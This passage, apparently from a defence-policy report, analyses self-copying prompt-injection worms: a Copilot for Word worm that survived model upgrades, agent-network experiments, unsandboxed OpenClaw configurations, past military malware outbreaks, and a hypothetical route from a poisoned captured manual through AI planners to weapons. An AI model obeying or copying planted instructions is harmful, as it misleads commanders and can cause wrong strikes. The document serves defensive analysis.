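Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March 2026 and waited 144 days to publish, although researchers usually wait 90. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes what happened during that time. In early April, Microsoft released a new version of Copilot's editing feature, and Måløy's original wording stopped working, but a reworded prompt still worked. On 14 July, Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5. By the next day, Måløy had the whole chain working again with modified instructions on the even newer GPT-5.6.

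The attack still worked on 28 July, when he published. It is unclear whether Microsoft has fixed it since. At the time of publication, The Hacker News found no entry for it in the public vulnerability databases and no separate Microsoft advisory.

Upgrading the model protected Microsoft's product for at most one day. This evidence comes from one researcher and one product, and one model in *Mind Viruses*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was completely immune to the texts that asked agents to carry out an action. Even so, the Pentagon can't assume that its policy of adopting new models quickly will remove old weaknesses.

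Måløy argues that no fix of this kind can stop the whole class of attack. A model has to read the attacker's text to decide whether it is malicious, and by then the text may already be influencing the decision. He compares this to running an unknown program to find out whether it is safe. He says a second model guarding the first has the same problem.

The argument shows only that a model can't judge such text perfectly. A model's judgment may still be useful, and the argument doesn't apply to checks made by ordinary software. Word, for instance, could withhold from the model any text that a human reader can't see. That would defeat Måløy's method of hiding the instructions, though an attacker could still put them in visible text deep in a long annex that nobody reads.

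Microsoft accepts part of this. In a June post about AI memory, it wrote that "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary" and recommended that deterministic software control access to memory. In response to the Word worm, it pointed to safeguards that block malicious instructions "at multiple points". It also advised customers to be cautious with unknown content and to review Copilot's output.

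Caution about unknown content helps mainly at the first hop, because after that the infected file comes from a colleague. Microsoft also inspects incoming e-mail, but a document drafted and shared inside the organisation may never pass through that check. A reviewer of the new report won't see the white text and would have to notice that the figures are wrong, which is easy when every number is halved but much harder if the attacker changes only one.

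iTnews also describes two other flaws that Måløy found in Copilot this year, neither of them self-copying. In one, a web page could make Copilot save a memory that followed the user from session to session until somebody deleted it by hand. Microsoft fixed that for all its customers. In the other, hidden instructions in e-mails from outside could change meeting times in Outlook's daily summary, put internal material into replies to the attacker, or make Copilot report a cyberattack that wasn't happening. The fix for this one works only if the organisation has switched on a setting that flags outside senders.

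The false claim of a cyberattack would be an effective payload in a headquarters, because staff who believed it might cut their own data links without the attacker having to break anything.

### Attacks with several stages

In a January 2026 survey, Brodt and colleagues use the word "promptware" for prompt injections that work like malware, in several stages from gaining access to doing harm. They reviewed 36 studies and incidents and found that at least 21 involved four or more of these stages.

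The survey's count includes both research demonstrations and real incidents, so it does not show how many victims there were. It also does not show how many of the attacks were worms, because moving to other systems is only one of the stages. An injection that gets into an assistant, stays in its memory, searches for data and sends it out has completed four stages without infecting another system. The survey is good evidence that injections can do more than produce one bad answer, but much weaker evidence that they spread.

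### Attempts on Moltbook

At its peak, Moltbook connected tens of thousands of agents, some of them running on OpenClaw. The agents read each other's posts, so the site looks like an ideal place for an injection worm. *Mind Viruses* also examined real activity on the site and identified several attempts to spread self-copying text, but found no evidence that any had been very successful.

"Very successful" does not rule out small successes. An injection with a reproduction number below 1 can still infect a handful of agents before it dies out, and such small outbreaks would be easy to overlook on a site this large.

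Public posts are also an incomplete record of infection, because they do not show what agents saved in their files or sent through other channels. OpenClaw connects to more than 50 messaging platforms, so text could enter an agent from a Moltbook post and leave in a private chat. Reworded copies are also harder to match than exact ones. A count of infected agents based on public posts can also be too high, because an agent that repeats a suspicious text may be warning others about it.

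The texts that spread in the *Mind Viruses* experiments often had a recognisable style, with a lot of talk about consciousness, persistence and resonance. A post in that style would be easier to find in an archive than an instruction disguised as office procedure, like Måløy's rule about tracking sources.

Still, the result matches what happened on the researchers' own imitation of the site, where agents distrusted posts and unrelated material drowned out the copies. Both obstacles would probably be weaker on a command network, where most messages come from known colleagues about a shared task and agents have good reason to act on them. There is also no sign that the attempts on Moltbook were backed by a state's effort. The lack of an outbreak there is evidence that casual attempts on a busy public site tend to fail, but it is weak evidence about how a prepared attack would fare on a smaller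 and more trusting network.

### How owners set up their agents

If somebody did find a text that spread well there, OpenClaw users would have few defences switched on. On 27 April 2026, *AgentWorm* collected every OpenClaw configuration file it could find through the code-sharing site GitHub. It found 104 files from 88 projects, of which 82 remained after duplicates and files that could not be parsed were removed. The 82 were a mix of files from agents in use, backups of earlier settings, and templates for people to copy.

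The researchers looked for three controls. Execution control limits which commands an agent may run. A sandbox runs the agent's tools in a temporary, sealed-off copy of the system, so any change to the agent's instruction files disappears when the session ends. Authentication checks who is allowed to connect to the agent.

| Type of file | Files | Execution control | Sandbox | Authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
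| Active deployments | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| User backups | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Community templates for Docker | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| All readable files | 82 | 3 | 0 | 51 |

(Docker is software for running programs in isolated containers. The last row includes 25 files that do not appear in the rows above.)

In *AgentWorm*'s tests, only the sandbox stopped the text from copying itself, and none of the 82 files had it enabled. Execution control blocked the payload but barely reduced the copying. Authentication wouldn't help, because the worm arrives through a channel the agent is already allowed to use.

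*AgentWorm* concludes that owners protect the wrong boundary. That is a fair description of the backups, where 29 of 36 owners had set up authentication and nothing else. It fits the 14 active deployments less well, because their owners seem to have protected hardly anything, and only two had set up authentication.

Fourteen is also a very small sample of more than 40,000 active agents. Even in a random sample, finding no sandbox in 14 deployments would be compatible with up to 23% of all deployments having one. This sample isn't random, since it includes only people who published their configuration files, and they may be less careful than people who didn't. An owner might also run OpenClaw inside a separate virtual machine, which the configuration file wouldn't show. That would protect the rest of the owner's computer, but the agent could still rewrite its own instructions and infect other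 agents.

The researchers also scanned 393 personality files that users can download for their agents. More than half contained no security instructions. The rest mostly had rules about privacy or forbidden topics, such as never recording passwords for other services. Very few, if any, told an agent to protect its own instruction files. The paper gives the number as zero in one place and "fewer than 5" in another.

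Some owners had tried the controls and stopped using them. The researchers found 14 complaints about OpenClaw's system for approving commands. One user reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and went back to an older version. Another found that permanently approving one harmless command also approved the program that runs all other commands.

These percentages don't carry over to armed forces, which can impose settings centrally more easily than hobbyists can. The complaints may still apply, because an operator under fire has even less patience for approval requests than somebody at home, and operators in the field are likely to switch off a control that takes up half an hour a day.

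## What past malware outbreaks on military networks show

There is no public record of a self-copying injection on a military network, but ordinary malware has got onto several. The armed forces affected kept sensitive networks apart from the internet, separated data by level of secrecy, and had rules about what staff could plug in and what they had to install. Command networks still rely on these protections, and three cases from 2008 to 2011 give some idea of how well they work.

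### agent.btz on American classified networks

Agent.btz was a worm that copied itself from a removable drive to a computer, and from there to any other drive plugged into it. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) describes it as a variant of SillyFDC, a worm that the security firm Symantec had rated "Very Low" risk in 2007. The fullest account is *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011), a Washington Post investigation based on interviews with two dozen current and former officials and others who knew the operation. In October 2008, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) found the worm on SIPRNet, the network for secret material. It had also reached JWICS, which carries top-secret information.

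William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, wrote in 2010 that a foreign intelligence agency had put the worm on a flash drive, which was then inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Nakashima's sources said instead that someone in Afghanistan, where the most infections occurred, had probably used a thumb drive at an internet café and later plugged it into a classified machine. In both accounts, a person carried the worm across the air gap. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the one that started the outbreak. Lynn said that until then "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated", according to CHDS, a US school of homeland security.

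An NSA analyst noticed the worm when it tried to contact a controlling computer for the instructions it needed to steal documents. By then it had been spreading for an unknown time, and a NATO government had found it on its own military computers four months earlier.

The NSA told the Pentagon's leaders about the worm on the evening of 24 October. By the next afternoon, its team had tested a program that answered the worm's signals and shut it down. The rest of the clean-up, called Operation Buckshot Yankee, took much longer because staff had to isolate infected computers, clean them and reformat their hard drives. General Kevin Chilton, who ran US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and still had no answer more than a month later.

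Nakashima dates the drop in new infections to early 2009, while Shachtman reports that the whole clean-up took nearly 14 months. Both can be right, because the reproduction number probably fell below 1 within a few months, and finding the remaining copies took most of another year.

Most of the known disruption came from the response to the worm. The Pentagon banned thumb drives worldwide from November 2008 until February 2010. Officers in the field objected because they used the drives to download combat imagery and share reports. Neither account mentions an operation that the worm itself stopped.

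Officials still disagreed years later about the purpose of agent.btz. Lynn called it a "digital beachhead" from which data could have gone to foreign servers. Officials who spoke to Nakashima said they had no evidence that the worm ever reached its controller or delivered a document. Some of them were sure that its makers had aimed it at the Pentagon, while others thought it might have come from Russian criminals. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security linked it to Russian intelligence in December 2016, according to the encyclopedia article *2008 malware infection of the United States Department of Defense*. Even if that link is correct, the Pentagon may not have been the intended target, since the worm had been circulating on the internet for months.

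Separating the networks did not stop the worm from getting into SIPRNet and JWICS, but it probably helped prevent the worm from sending secrets out, because both networks had very few connections to the internet.

### Conficker on the French Navy's network

Conficker was more capable because it could spread across a local network through a flaw in Windows, as well as on removable drives. Microsoft had released a patch in October 2008. French forces had mostly not installed it by January 2009, according to press reports that Willsher (2009) summarised in *French fighter planes grounded by computer virus*.

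The Conficker worm spread on Intramar, the French navy's internal network for unclassified work. CIO Australia's *Conficker worm sinks French navy network* reported that the navy suspected someone had brought the worm in on a USB drive, probably a member of staff who had been working at home. The navy cut Intramar's links to other systems, but the worm had already reached some computers at the Villacoublay air base and in an army signals regiment. Commanders told staff not to switch on their computers, and parts of the navy went back to telephone, fax and post.

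Sources disagree on whether the worm grounded aircraft. The newspaper Libération reported that the navy's Rafale fighters could not take off on 15 and 16 January because they could not download their flight plans, which they eventually received through another system. *French Navy Rafales grounded by a computer virus* (Cenciotti, 2009) also states that the jets were grounded. But the navy's spokesman, Jérôme Erulin, denied it and said that operational networks were much more secure. *Windows Worm Didn't Ground French Planes, Official Claims* (Claburn, 2009) reports that a defence ministry spokesperson also denied it.

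The two versions may be compatible. If flight plans were stored in a database on the office network, the worm could have delayed aircraft without infecting any system the navy called operational. No public document confirms this, so the grounding remains a plausible press report.

The accounts differ even on the date of discovery. Erulin gave 12 January and Willsher gave 21 January, though Willsher's date is hard to reconcile with her statement that the navy's chiefs began to act on the 16th. None of these accounts includes the date the clean-up ended.

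The navy said that Sicmar, the network for its most sensitive documents, escaped infection. This is the best evidence in any of the three cases that separation can work. In August 2009 the defence ministry told parliament that systems used to direct forces were "totalement cloisonnés" (completely partitioned) (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 53067*). But three years later, in slides for a security conference, the officer in charge of French military cyber defence warned that physical separation was no longer a sufficient barrier (Coustillière, 2012).

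Rear Admiral Arnaud Coustillière also told a parliamentary committee that incidents in 2009, which he didn't name, had shown that the ministry had no structure able to handle large infections. He said its main departments had not coordinated their responses well enough (Assemblée nationale, *Audition du contre-amiral Arnaud Coustillière*, 2013).

### Malware on drone ground stations at Creech

In September 2011, the military's Host-Based Security System detected malware on computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where pilots fly Predator and Reaper drones over distant war zones. The Pentagon had sped up the system's introduction because of agent.btz. *Computer Virus Hits U.S. Drone Fleet* (Shachtman, 2011) broke the story and reported that the malware was recording pilots' keystrokes. "We keep wiping it off, and it keeps coming back," one source told Shachtman. The malware had reached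 both classified and unclassified machines.

The Air Force disagreed on several points. Air Force Space Command's press release *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011) describes the program as a credential stealer, which takes passwords and other log-in details, and calls it more of a nuisance than a threat. The infected computers supported drone operations but were separate from the system pilots use to fly the aircraft. They ran backup power, environmental controls and workstations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Force says drone computer virus poses ‘no threat’* (2011). Both sides agreed that missions continued.

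Accounts of the discovery contradict each other. According to the release, the 24th Air Force, which defends the service's networks, found the malware on 15 September and told the base. But *Get Hacked, Don’t Tell* (Shachtman, 2011) cites a source in Air Force network operations who said the 24th learned of it from the press, after Creech had kept it quiet for two weeks. The Air Force did not say whether it had removed the malware (Nextgov, *Air Force disputes drone virus reports*, 2011), so the length of the clean-up is unknown.

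The Air Force volunteered that it had found the Creech malware on portable hard drives it had approved for moving information between systems. This is the most important detail for injected text because staff were supposed to use those drives, whereas in Afghanistan somebody had probably broken a rule and in France administrators had neglected a repair. F. E. Warren Air Force Base's *Flash media possible cause of Predator Drone virus* (2011) suggests that the malware came from a network with public connections, but it relies on the original press story and is not independent confirmation.

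The Creech malware may not have copied itself. Nextgov calls it a worm, but the Air Force does not. It returned after each cleaning, which could mean either that it spread itself through the drives or that staff kept reintroducing it by accident.

### How the public learned of these cases

These cases are a selected sample. Lynn disclosed agent.btz almost two years after the event, in an article that argued for a new defence strategy. Insiders told a reporter about the Creech infection, and the Air Force then declassified part of the story to rebut him. In France, newspapers reported effects that the navy denied. Infections that administrators removed in an afternoon, or that nobody noticed, would probably never have become public.

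In January 2009, malware disrupted computers on British warships and air force bases, and some systems were still unavailable two weeks later, according to IT Pro's *Virus still infecting Ministry of Defence systems*. The Ministry of Defence said the malware did not affect military operations.

The cases show that self-spreading software can reach classified networks, and that it needn't be very sophisticated. Route Fifty's *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (2010) quotes Lynn, who conceded that agent.btz was not the most capable threat, "but that's the point". The cases can't give an infection rate, because nobody has published how many military networks stayed uninfected in the same years.

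### What carries over to injected text

A prompt injection could cross an air gap as agent.btz did, and probably more easily. Administrators can block a worm like agent.btz by switching off the Windows feature that automatically starts programs on a newly inserted drive. An injection doesn't need that feature. It can be in a report that someone copies across on purpose, and it takes effect when an agent reads it. A scanner that looks for malicious programs would not detect it. The Pentagon's effort to move more data between levels of classification would create more such transfers, though many would presumably go through controlled gateways rather than on drives.

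Reinfection from places nobody has cleaned is also likely to be a problem. Stored reports, shared databases and agents' own notes would play the same role as the thousands of thumb drives in Operation Buckshot Yankee. Reformatting an agent's computer would not remove copies in shared storage.

The American and French commanders both struggled to find out which computers they had. According to Libération, the French chiefs of staff did not know how many machines were vulnerable. The problem could be worse with agents, because a list of computers won't show which agents run on them or which data stores those agents read.

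The French case also shows that defenders can cause much of the disruption an attacker wants. The navy cut its own links to stop Conficker, which was probably sensible, but it lost e-mail and web access on that network. An injection could cause the same disruption by planting a false alarm.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Once analysts have a copy of a code worm, they can derive a signature, a pattern of data that antivirus software looks for on every machine. But signatures can miss new variants. The NSA had to search outside the military's networks for new variants of agent.btz, and Cert-IST (2008), a French computer security team, warned that up-to-date antivirus software seemed to miss some versions of Conficker. Somebody generally has to write each new variant of a code worm, whereas a language model can reword an injection any time it passes it on, as happened in the simulated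 chemistry laboratory. Signatures would still catch some injections, because many of the most successful texts in *Mind Viruses* were copied word for word.

Another difference is that no existing update fixes prompt injection. The French Navy could have kept Conficker from using the Windows flaw by installing an update that was already three months old.

On the other hand, a code worm needs only a computer with the right flaw, and in 2009 a large share of the world's Windows machines had one. An injection is less certain to work because it needs a model that follows its instructions, and some don't. Past outbreaks may therefore overstate how reliably an injection would spread from one machine to the next.

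Past outbreaks may also understate how fast a self-copying prompt injection would spread. Agent.btz crossed between networks only when someone carried a drive from one to another. An entry in a shared data layer is immediately available to every agent with access. It also passes through the firewalls that usually kept Conficker inside one local network, because the data layer is designed to send entries through them.

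Detection could be harder too. The NSA found agent.btz because it was sending out requests for instructions. An injected instruction to lower the priority of reports from one sector would need nothing further from outside, so it would send no such signal. An injection meant to steal secrets or fetch new orders would have to get a message out of the closed network, so separation from outside networks would still help against it.

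## Tracing a poisoned report from sensor to planner to weapon

No one has publicly tested a self-copying injection on a military network, so any account of how one could get from an enemy's document to a weapon is hypothetical, including the one below. Military and security writers have warned about injection since at least 2025, but most of their warnings are also based on judgement.

### What the warnings are based on

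In November 2025 Defense News reported that current and former officers expect adversaries to inject instructions into chatbots to steal files or mislead users. Liav Caspi, who served in the Israeli military's cyberwarfare unit and co-founded the firm Legit Security, said a successful injection is "like having a spy in your ranks". The injections in the article all involve commercial products. In one, a user asked OpenAI's Atlas browser to analyse a file about horses, and it replied with a phrase from commands hidden in the file.

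The article also covers an exercise in September 2025 in which an AI attacker beat the human defenders, even though they could watch everything it sent. The attacker scanned networks, created fake accounts and broke in. This was ordinary hacking done very fast, so it is not evidence about prompt injection.

*Cybersecurity Challenges and Mitigations for LLMs in DoD Applications*, a 2025 conference paper by Yorkman and Reith of the US Air Force Institute of Technology, reviews existing research and includes no new tests. Yorkman and Reith warn that an enemy could use manipulated prompts to produce convincing but false intelligence reports, and that software for monitoring a model's output is often too slow and inaccurate during critical missions. They recommend retrieval-augmented generation as a "powerful defense" against false output because it bases answers on verified documents. This defense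 fails if someone has poisoned the documents, as with Morris II.

*Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) is a perspective paper without experiments that describes four threats to models that allied countries train together. Shorter statements from FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, and Messier 42's *Rethinking Trust* (2025), a company's note from a NATO research meeting, only list injection as a risk.

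*The Agentic Kill Chain* (Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, April 2026) gives the most detailed account of the mechanism. It follows an attack through four stages: what an agent reads, how it reasons, which other agents it influences, and what happens in the world as a result. The paper traces an invented case of financial fraud and describes this as validating the framework. An invented case can show that the stages fit together, but not that the attack would work.

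### The route of a captured document

Suppose soldiers capture and scan a manual in which the enemy has planted a paragraph addressed to AI systems. A translation agent puts the manual into English, and a summarising agent condenses it into a short report for the shared data layer. Planning agents in two brigades, A and B, read reports from that layer and propose tasks. After an officer approves a task, software sends it to a weapon as a message with fixed fields for position, time and type of munition.

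Armed forces already have, or could buy, most of these pieces. Fortune (2024) reported that the company Primer AI, which listed two unnamed intelligence agencies as customers, offered AI-powered search in 100 languages across sources such as Telegram. IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Under Fire After US Defence Department Caught Asking AI Chatbot* reports that a Pentagon team in Hawaii has built more than 20 agents for sailors and helped automate operational reporting and briefing preparation. How these pieces connect on a real network is not public, so the answers in this table are assumptions.

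| Boundary | What happens to the words | Does the next reader open them automatically? | Can it write onward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document to translation agent | They pass verbatim | Yes | Yes, a translation |
| Translation to summarising agent | They pass in full, in English | Yes | Yes, a summary |
| Summary to shared data layer | Only what the summary kept passes | No model reads them here | It serves the entry to both brigades |
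| Shared data layer to planning agents | They pass as stored | Only if a feed or search brings them up | Yes, plans, notes and proposed tasks |
| Planning agent to weapon | No words pass, only values | Yes, ordinary software does | Only status reports |

At the first boundary, a translation agent that resists injection is more likely to pass the planted instruction on, because it translates the instruction faithfully along with the rest of the report. An agent that obeyed it might stop translating, and somebody would notice. Researchers have studied injection against translation models since at least 2024, when *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models* appeared. But a model can pass such a test by continuing to translate and still send the instruction to the next agent.

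The summary is the hardest boundary for planted text to cross, because a 40-page manual becomes a paragraph and most of its sentences disappear. The text gets through if the summarising agent obeys it and copies it, or if the agent quotes it for another reason, such as to warn the reader. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) took 100 injections from real web pages, asked models to summarise the pages, and checked separately whether each model obeyed the injection and whether it pointed it out. If a summary points out an injection by quoting it, the planner still receives the injected words. The warning probably makes them much less dangerous, since an explicit warning stopped nearly all spread in one of the *Mind Viruses* experiments.

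A planning agent may still read text that the summarising agent left out. Intelligence reports often cite their source material so that readers can check it. If the entry in the shared data layer links to the full translation, a planning agent that follows the link reads the whole paragraph. Human analysts should be able to open the original, but it is less clear that a planning agent should.

A planning agent that ignored all reports about the enemy would be very secure but useless to the brigade, because its job is to change plans when reports change. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that keeping outside data away from an agent's decisions as a defence can make the agent much less useful on complex tasks. It also argues that earlier tests overrated such defences by focusing on tasks for which the agent didn't need the outside text.

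### Where the text ends up

In the mildest outcome, the instruction reaches planner A, which obeys it and tries to copy it into everything it writes. The tasking message has no room for a sentence, and the weapon has no language model to read one, so the copying stops there. This protection depends on the message actually having no free-text field and on there being no agent between the planner and the weapon, for instance one that rewrites tasks for a drone crew.

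The instruction can also keep copying itself between planners. Planner A writes an assessment containing the instruction into the shared data layer, planner B reads it and does the same, and A later reads B's. If administrators clean A on Monday, it can pick up the instruction again from B's assessment on Tuesday. The weapon never receives the instruction, but both brigades may now give low priority to the same sector. An officer who compares the two assessments will see that they agree and may take that as confirmation, although both come from a single planted paragraph. An enemy that wants to hide something may gain more from this than from one misdirected strike.

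In the third and most serious outcome, Planner A reads the instruction and proposes the wrong position, the officer approves it, and the weapon receives a valid task from an authorised sender. The instruction doesn't have to appear in the last message, because it has already changed the planner's choice and the weapon needs only the coordinates. A filter that checks the weapon's incoming messages for suspicious text would find none. Piccardo and colleagues describe a related gap in A2A, a protocol developed by Google for messages between agents. It checks who is making a request, but not why, or whether the request fits the sender's role.

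Restricting the planner to a list of permitted actions is a partial safeguard. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) tested this on a system called Jev, using goals and attack texts from earlier research but replacing free-form answers with a closed set of choices. The injected text changed the probabilities that Jev assigned to the actions, but it did not cause widespread hijacking. A small change in probability makes no difference when one option is clearly best, but it could reverse the decision when two targets are almost equally good. The list also has to exclude the wrong target, which is impossible if the enemy wants a legitimate weapon to attack a plausible but worthless position.

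### Valid tasks from bad information

Two events in the war with Iran show how an error can still look normal when it reaches the point of action. No one has reported that either involved an injection.

In spring 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen's (2026) CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed that the report was false. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest, and it had combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into the standard format for intelligence reports, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Commanders treated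 it like any other report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation.

The account rests on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command had issued a statement. If the account is right, a single chatbot answer got from an analyst's screen to airborne aircraft without anything copying itself. Putting the answer into a standard format helped it get through, because the format didn't show where the contents came from. The format would also hide the source of a plan from a planner altered by an injection.

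The other event was a US strike on an Iranian school that killed more than 150 people. Sources told CNN that Central Command had produced the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school, according to Military Times. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. Sources cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blame people, although early suspicion fell on AI. Whoever was responsible, a weapon system cannot detect an error in the underlying record from a correctly formatted position.

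Both events weaken the case for worrying about injection in particular, because an enemy could perhaps get the same wrong task by planting an ordinary false report that contains no instruction to an AI. But an injection can also influence how the planner treats other reports. Staff can compare a false claim about a bridge with a photograph of the bridge, but a planner that has accepted an instruction to distrust photographs of that area won't flag the contradiction.

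The officer's approval is the last chance to stop the task, but it may be a weaker safeguard than it appears. According to Defense One (2026), Wharton researchers found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on the model's judgement even when they know it is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". In the scenario, the altered planner also wrote the reasons the officer reads. The case of the Chinese ship shows that human checks can still work, but there they worked only after people examined what the finished report was based on.

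### A store that many units read

A shared data layer gives both brigades the poisoned entry at once, and it may also make the entry more persuasive. *GitInject* (2026) tested two attacks on an AI assistant that reviews changes to software, using a model to reword each attack ten times. All 20 versions worked when placed in the project's own configuration file, and none worked when placed in the description that accompanies a proposed change.

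The location of the text mattered far more than its wording, at least for that assistant, which ran only on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A configuration file is an extreme case because the assistant is supposed to take instructions from it. An intelligence store should contain only information, but developers may tell a planning agent to treat it as authoritative. The agent might then give a planted sentence more weight there than in the original manual. Shared stores would be safer if entries identified any outside document they came from.

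AI systems still have patchy access to data, which limits how far a poisoned report can spread. In GovCIO Media's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield*, Robert Shaffer, deputy director of intelligence at US Space Command, said the toughest challenge was adoption, including running AI "in the right enclave" with access to the material it needs.

### Exchange between allies

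The paper by Lee and colleagues is about a different way an attack can spread between allies. In federated learning, each country trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends its partners only the updated weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A server combines the updates into a new version for everyone. A dishonest partner could train its copy on false statements, and each round of updates would carry the effect to the others.

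Much of what the paper calls prompt injection here is data poisoning by its own definitions. It defines injection as acting on a model after deployment and data poisoning as tampering with training data, but then describes an attacker who alters training inputs. This matters because operators can remove an injection by deleting the document that carries it, while false beliefs in a model's weights remain until someone retrains the model or restores an earlier version.

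An injection worm would travel in the reports that allies send each other. Suppose brigade A sends a partner country an assessment that contains a planted instruction. The people who approve its release check for secrets, not for planted instructions. The partner's translation agent translates the instruction with the rest of the text, and the partner's planner may repeat it in a report that comes back to brigade A under the partner's name. By then, brigade A's staff may have cleaned their own store, but they have no authority to clean the partner's.

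Still, allies usually share less with each other than two brigades of the same army do, and much of what they share is finished reports that have already been summarized several times. The injected text could easily be lost before it reaches the ally. The bigger danger is probably that the ally's reports bring it back, which can reinfect a network that has been cleaned and make one planted claim look like the independent view of two countries.

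### Different models and broken links

At the end of August 2026, the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, according to the commentary *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026). With models from several companies, the Pentagon could use different ones at different points in the chain, so that the instruction would have to work on each of them. If planners A and B use different models, B may reject an instruction that A obeys, and staff would then see two conflicting assessments. The conflict would be a useful warning if somebody investigates it instead of just picking the more convenient answer.

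But a single altered planner is enough to produce a wrong task. A mixture of models that halves the number of infected agents may therefore do little to prevent the third outcome, and adding more models gives the enemy more chances to find a planner that follows the injected instructions.

Jamming and poor connections also slow the text down, which matters because some instructions go out of date quickly. An instruction about a particular bridge or convoy may be useless two days later, even if it is still being copied. General instructions, such as one to distrust a certain type of sensor, stay useful much longer.

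Clean-up can't reach a disconnected unit either, so planner B may keep proposing tasks based on the bad entry until the link returns. B's stored assessments will then probably be among the first things to synchronise.

### Whether a worm is worth the trouble

An attacker who can already reach a well-placed agent gains little from a worm. If the attacker's document goes straight to planner A, an ordinary injection can produce the wrong task. Each additional copy of a worm gives investigators more evidence, and text that has to copy itself as well as mislead the planner is longer and can fail in more ways. The attacker also can't control where the worm spreads, and it might reach the attacker's own agents if they process intercepted reports.

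The usual reply is that the agents that read outside material seldom have authority. In the scenario, the translation agent reads the enemy's words but can't propose a target. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats injection as only the first of seven steps in an attack, and lists movement to other systems as a separate step just before the attacker's final objective. Zha and Wang demonstrated such movement in a civilian framework, where a restricted agent passed the injected text to one that could run programs.

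Caspi advises limiting what an agent can reach. He told Defense News that an injection in Ask Sage, a tool that lets Army users restrict which data a model can access, would be like an insider who can't leave one room. The summarising agent is similarly restricted, since it can only read translations and write summaries. But its summaries go to planners, who act on them.

This reply shows that an attacker may need the text to pass through several agents, which is a weaker requirement than an outbreak. Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose a planted paragraph has a 10% chance of getting through the summary, a 30% chance that a particular planner then retrieves it, and a 30% chance that the planner obeys. One document succeeds 0.9% of the time. If the attempts are independent, 100 documents give the enemy about a 60% chance of altering that planner at least once, and the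 planner doesn't have to copy anything. (Attempts with the same text on the same model aren't really independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, and 100 planted documents are easier to notice than one.)

Suppose the altered planner copies the text into its assessments and nine other planners read them, each with the same 30% chance of retrieving the text and 30% chance of obeying and copying it. Each infected planner then infects 0.81 others on average, so in a large network the outbreak reaches an average of about five planners before it dies out. Under these assumptions, the worm spreads a rare success to several planners, and the attacker doesn't need to know which one matters.

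A worm's value to an attacker depends on how the network separates agents that read reports from agents with authority to act on them. The Pentagon describes Agent Network as using agents to scan intelligence and turn it into options for a commander. If the same agent reads the enemy's text and proposes the target, the attacker can cause one wrong task without a worm, and would want a worm mainly to reach many commands or to survive a clean-up.

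## Drone swarms coordinated by language models

In the captured-document example, the copying stopped at the weapon because the weapon had no language model to read the text. Drone swarms could remove that barrier. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate their movements with little help from an operator. Developers already use language models to direct swarms, and some plans would have the drones divide the work among themselves.

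### Where the model sits

A swarm's exposure depends mainly on where its language model runs. In some designs, the model runs on the ground and translates an operator's words into fixed commands, such as a new position for each drone. The drones run ordinary software and never receive the operator's words. An injection might make the model issue a wrong command, but it can't copy itself into a drone.

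In other swarms, one model acts as a central planner that reads reports from all the drones and decides what each should do. The drones still receive only commands, so injected text can't spread to them. But if it infects the planner's context, it affects the whole swarm, because the planner directs every drone.

An injection worm could spread through the swarm itself only if each drone carried its own language model and sent the others messages in natural language. Any of these messages could then carry the worm to another drone.

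Real systems can combine these roles. A translator that also receives live reports from the drones is partly a central planner, and outside text can reach it through those reports.

### The Pentagon's two swarm programmes

On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon opened a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken or typed instructions into orders for a fleet of unmanned vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit's announcement, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), lists the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group as partners. Companies compete in rounds, and those that fail a round are eliminated.

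The best account of each company's role is in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and a document from one team. In that team's entry, Applied Intuition provides the interface and some digital commands, Sierra Nevada Corporation does the integration, and Noda AI supplies the software that controls the drones. Two sources said that OpenAI's model would only translate voice commands and would not operate the swarm or choose targets, which would make at least OpenAI's part a translator design. The report does not cover whether Noda's software contains its own language model.

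SpaceX and xAI, by contrast, are working together on the entire project, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Anthropic also submitted a proposal, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported. Google's entry was successful, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

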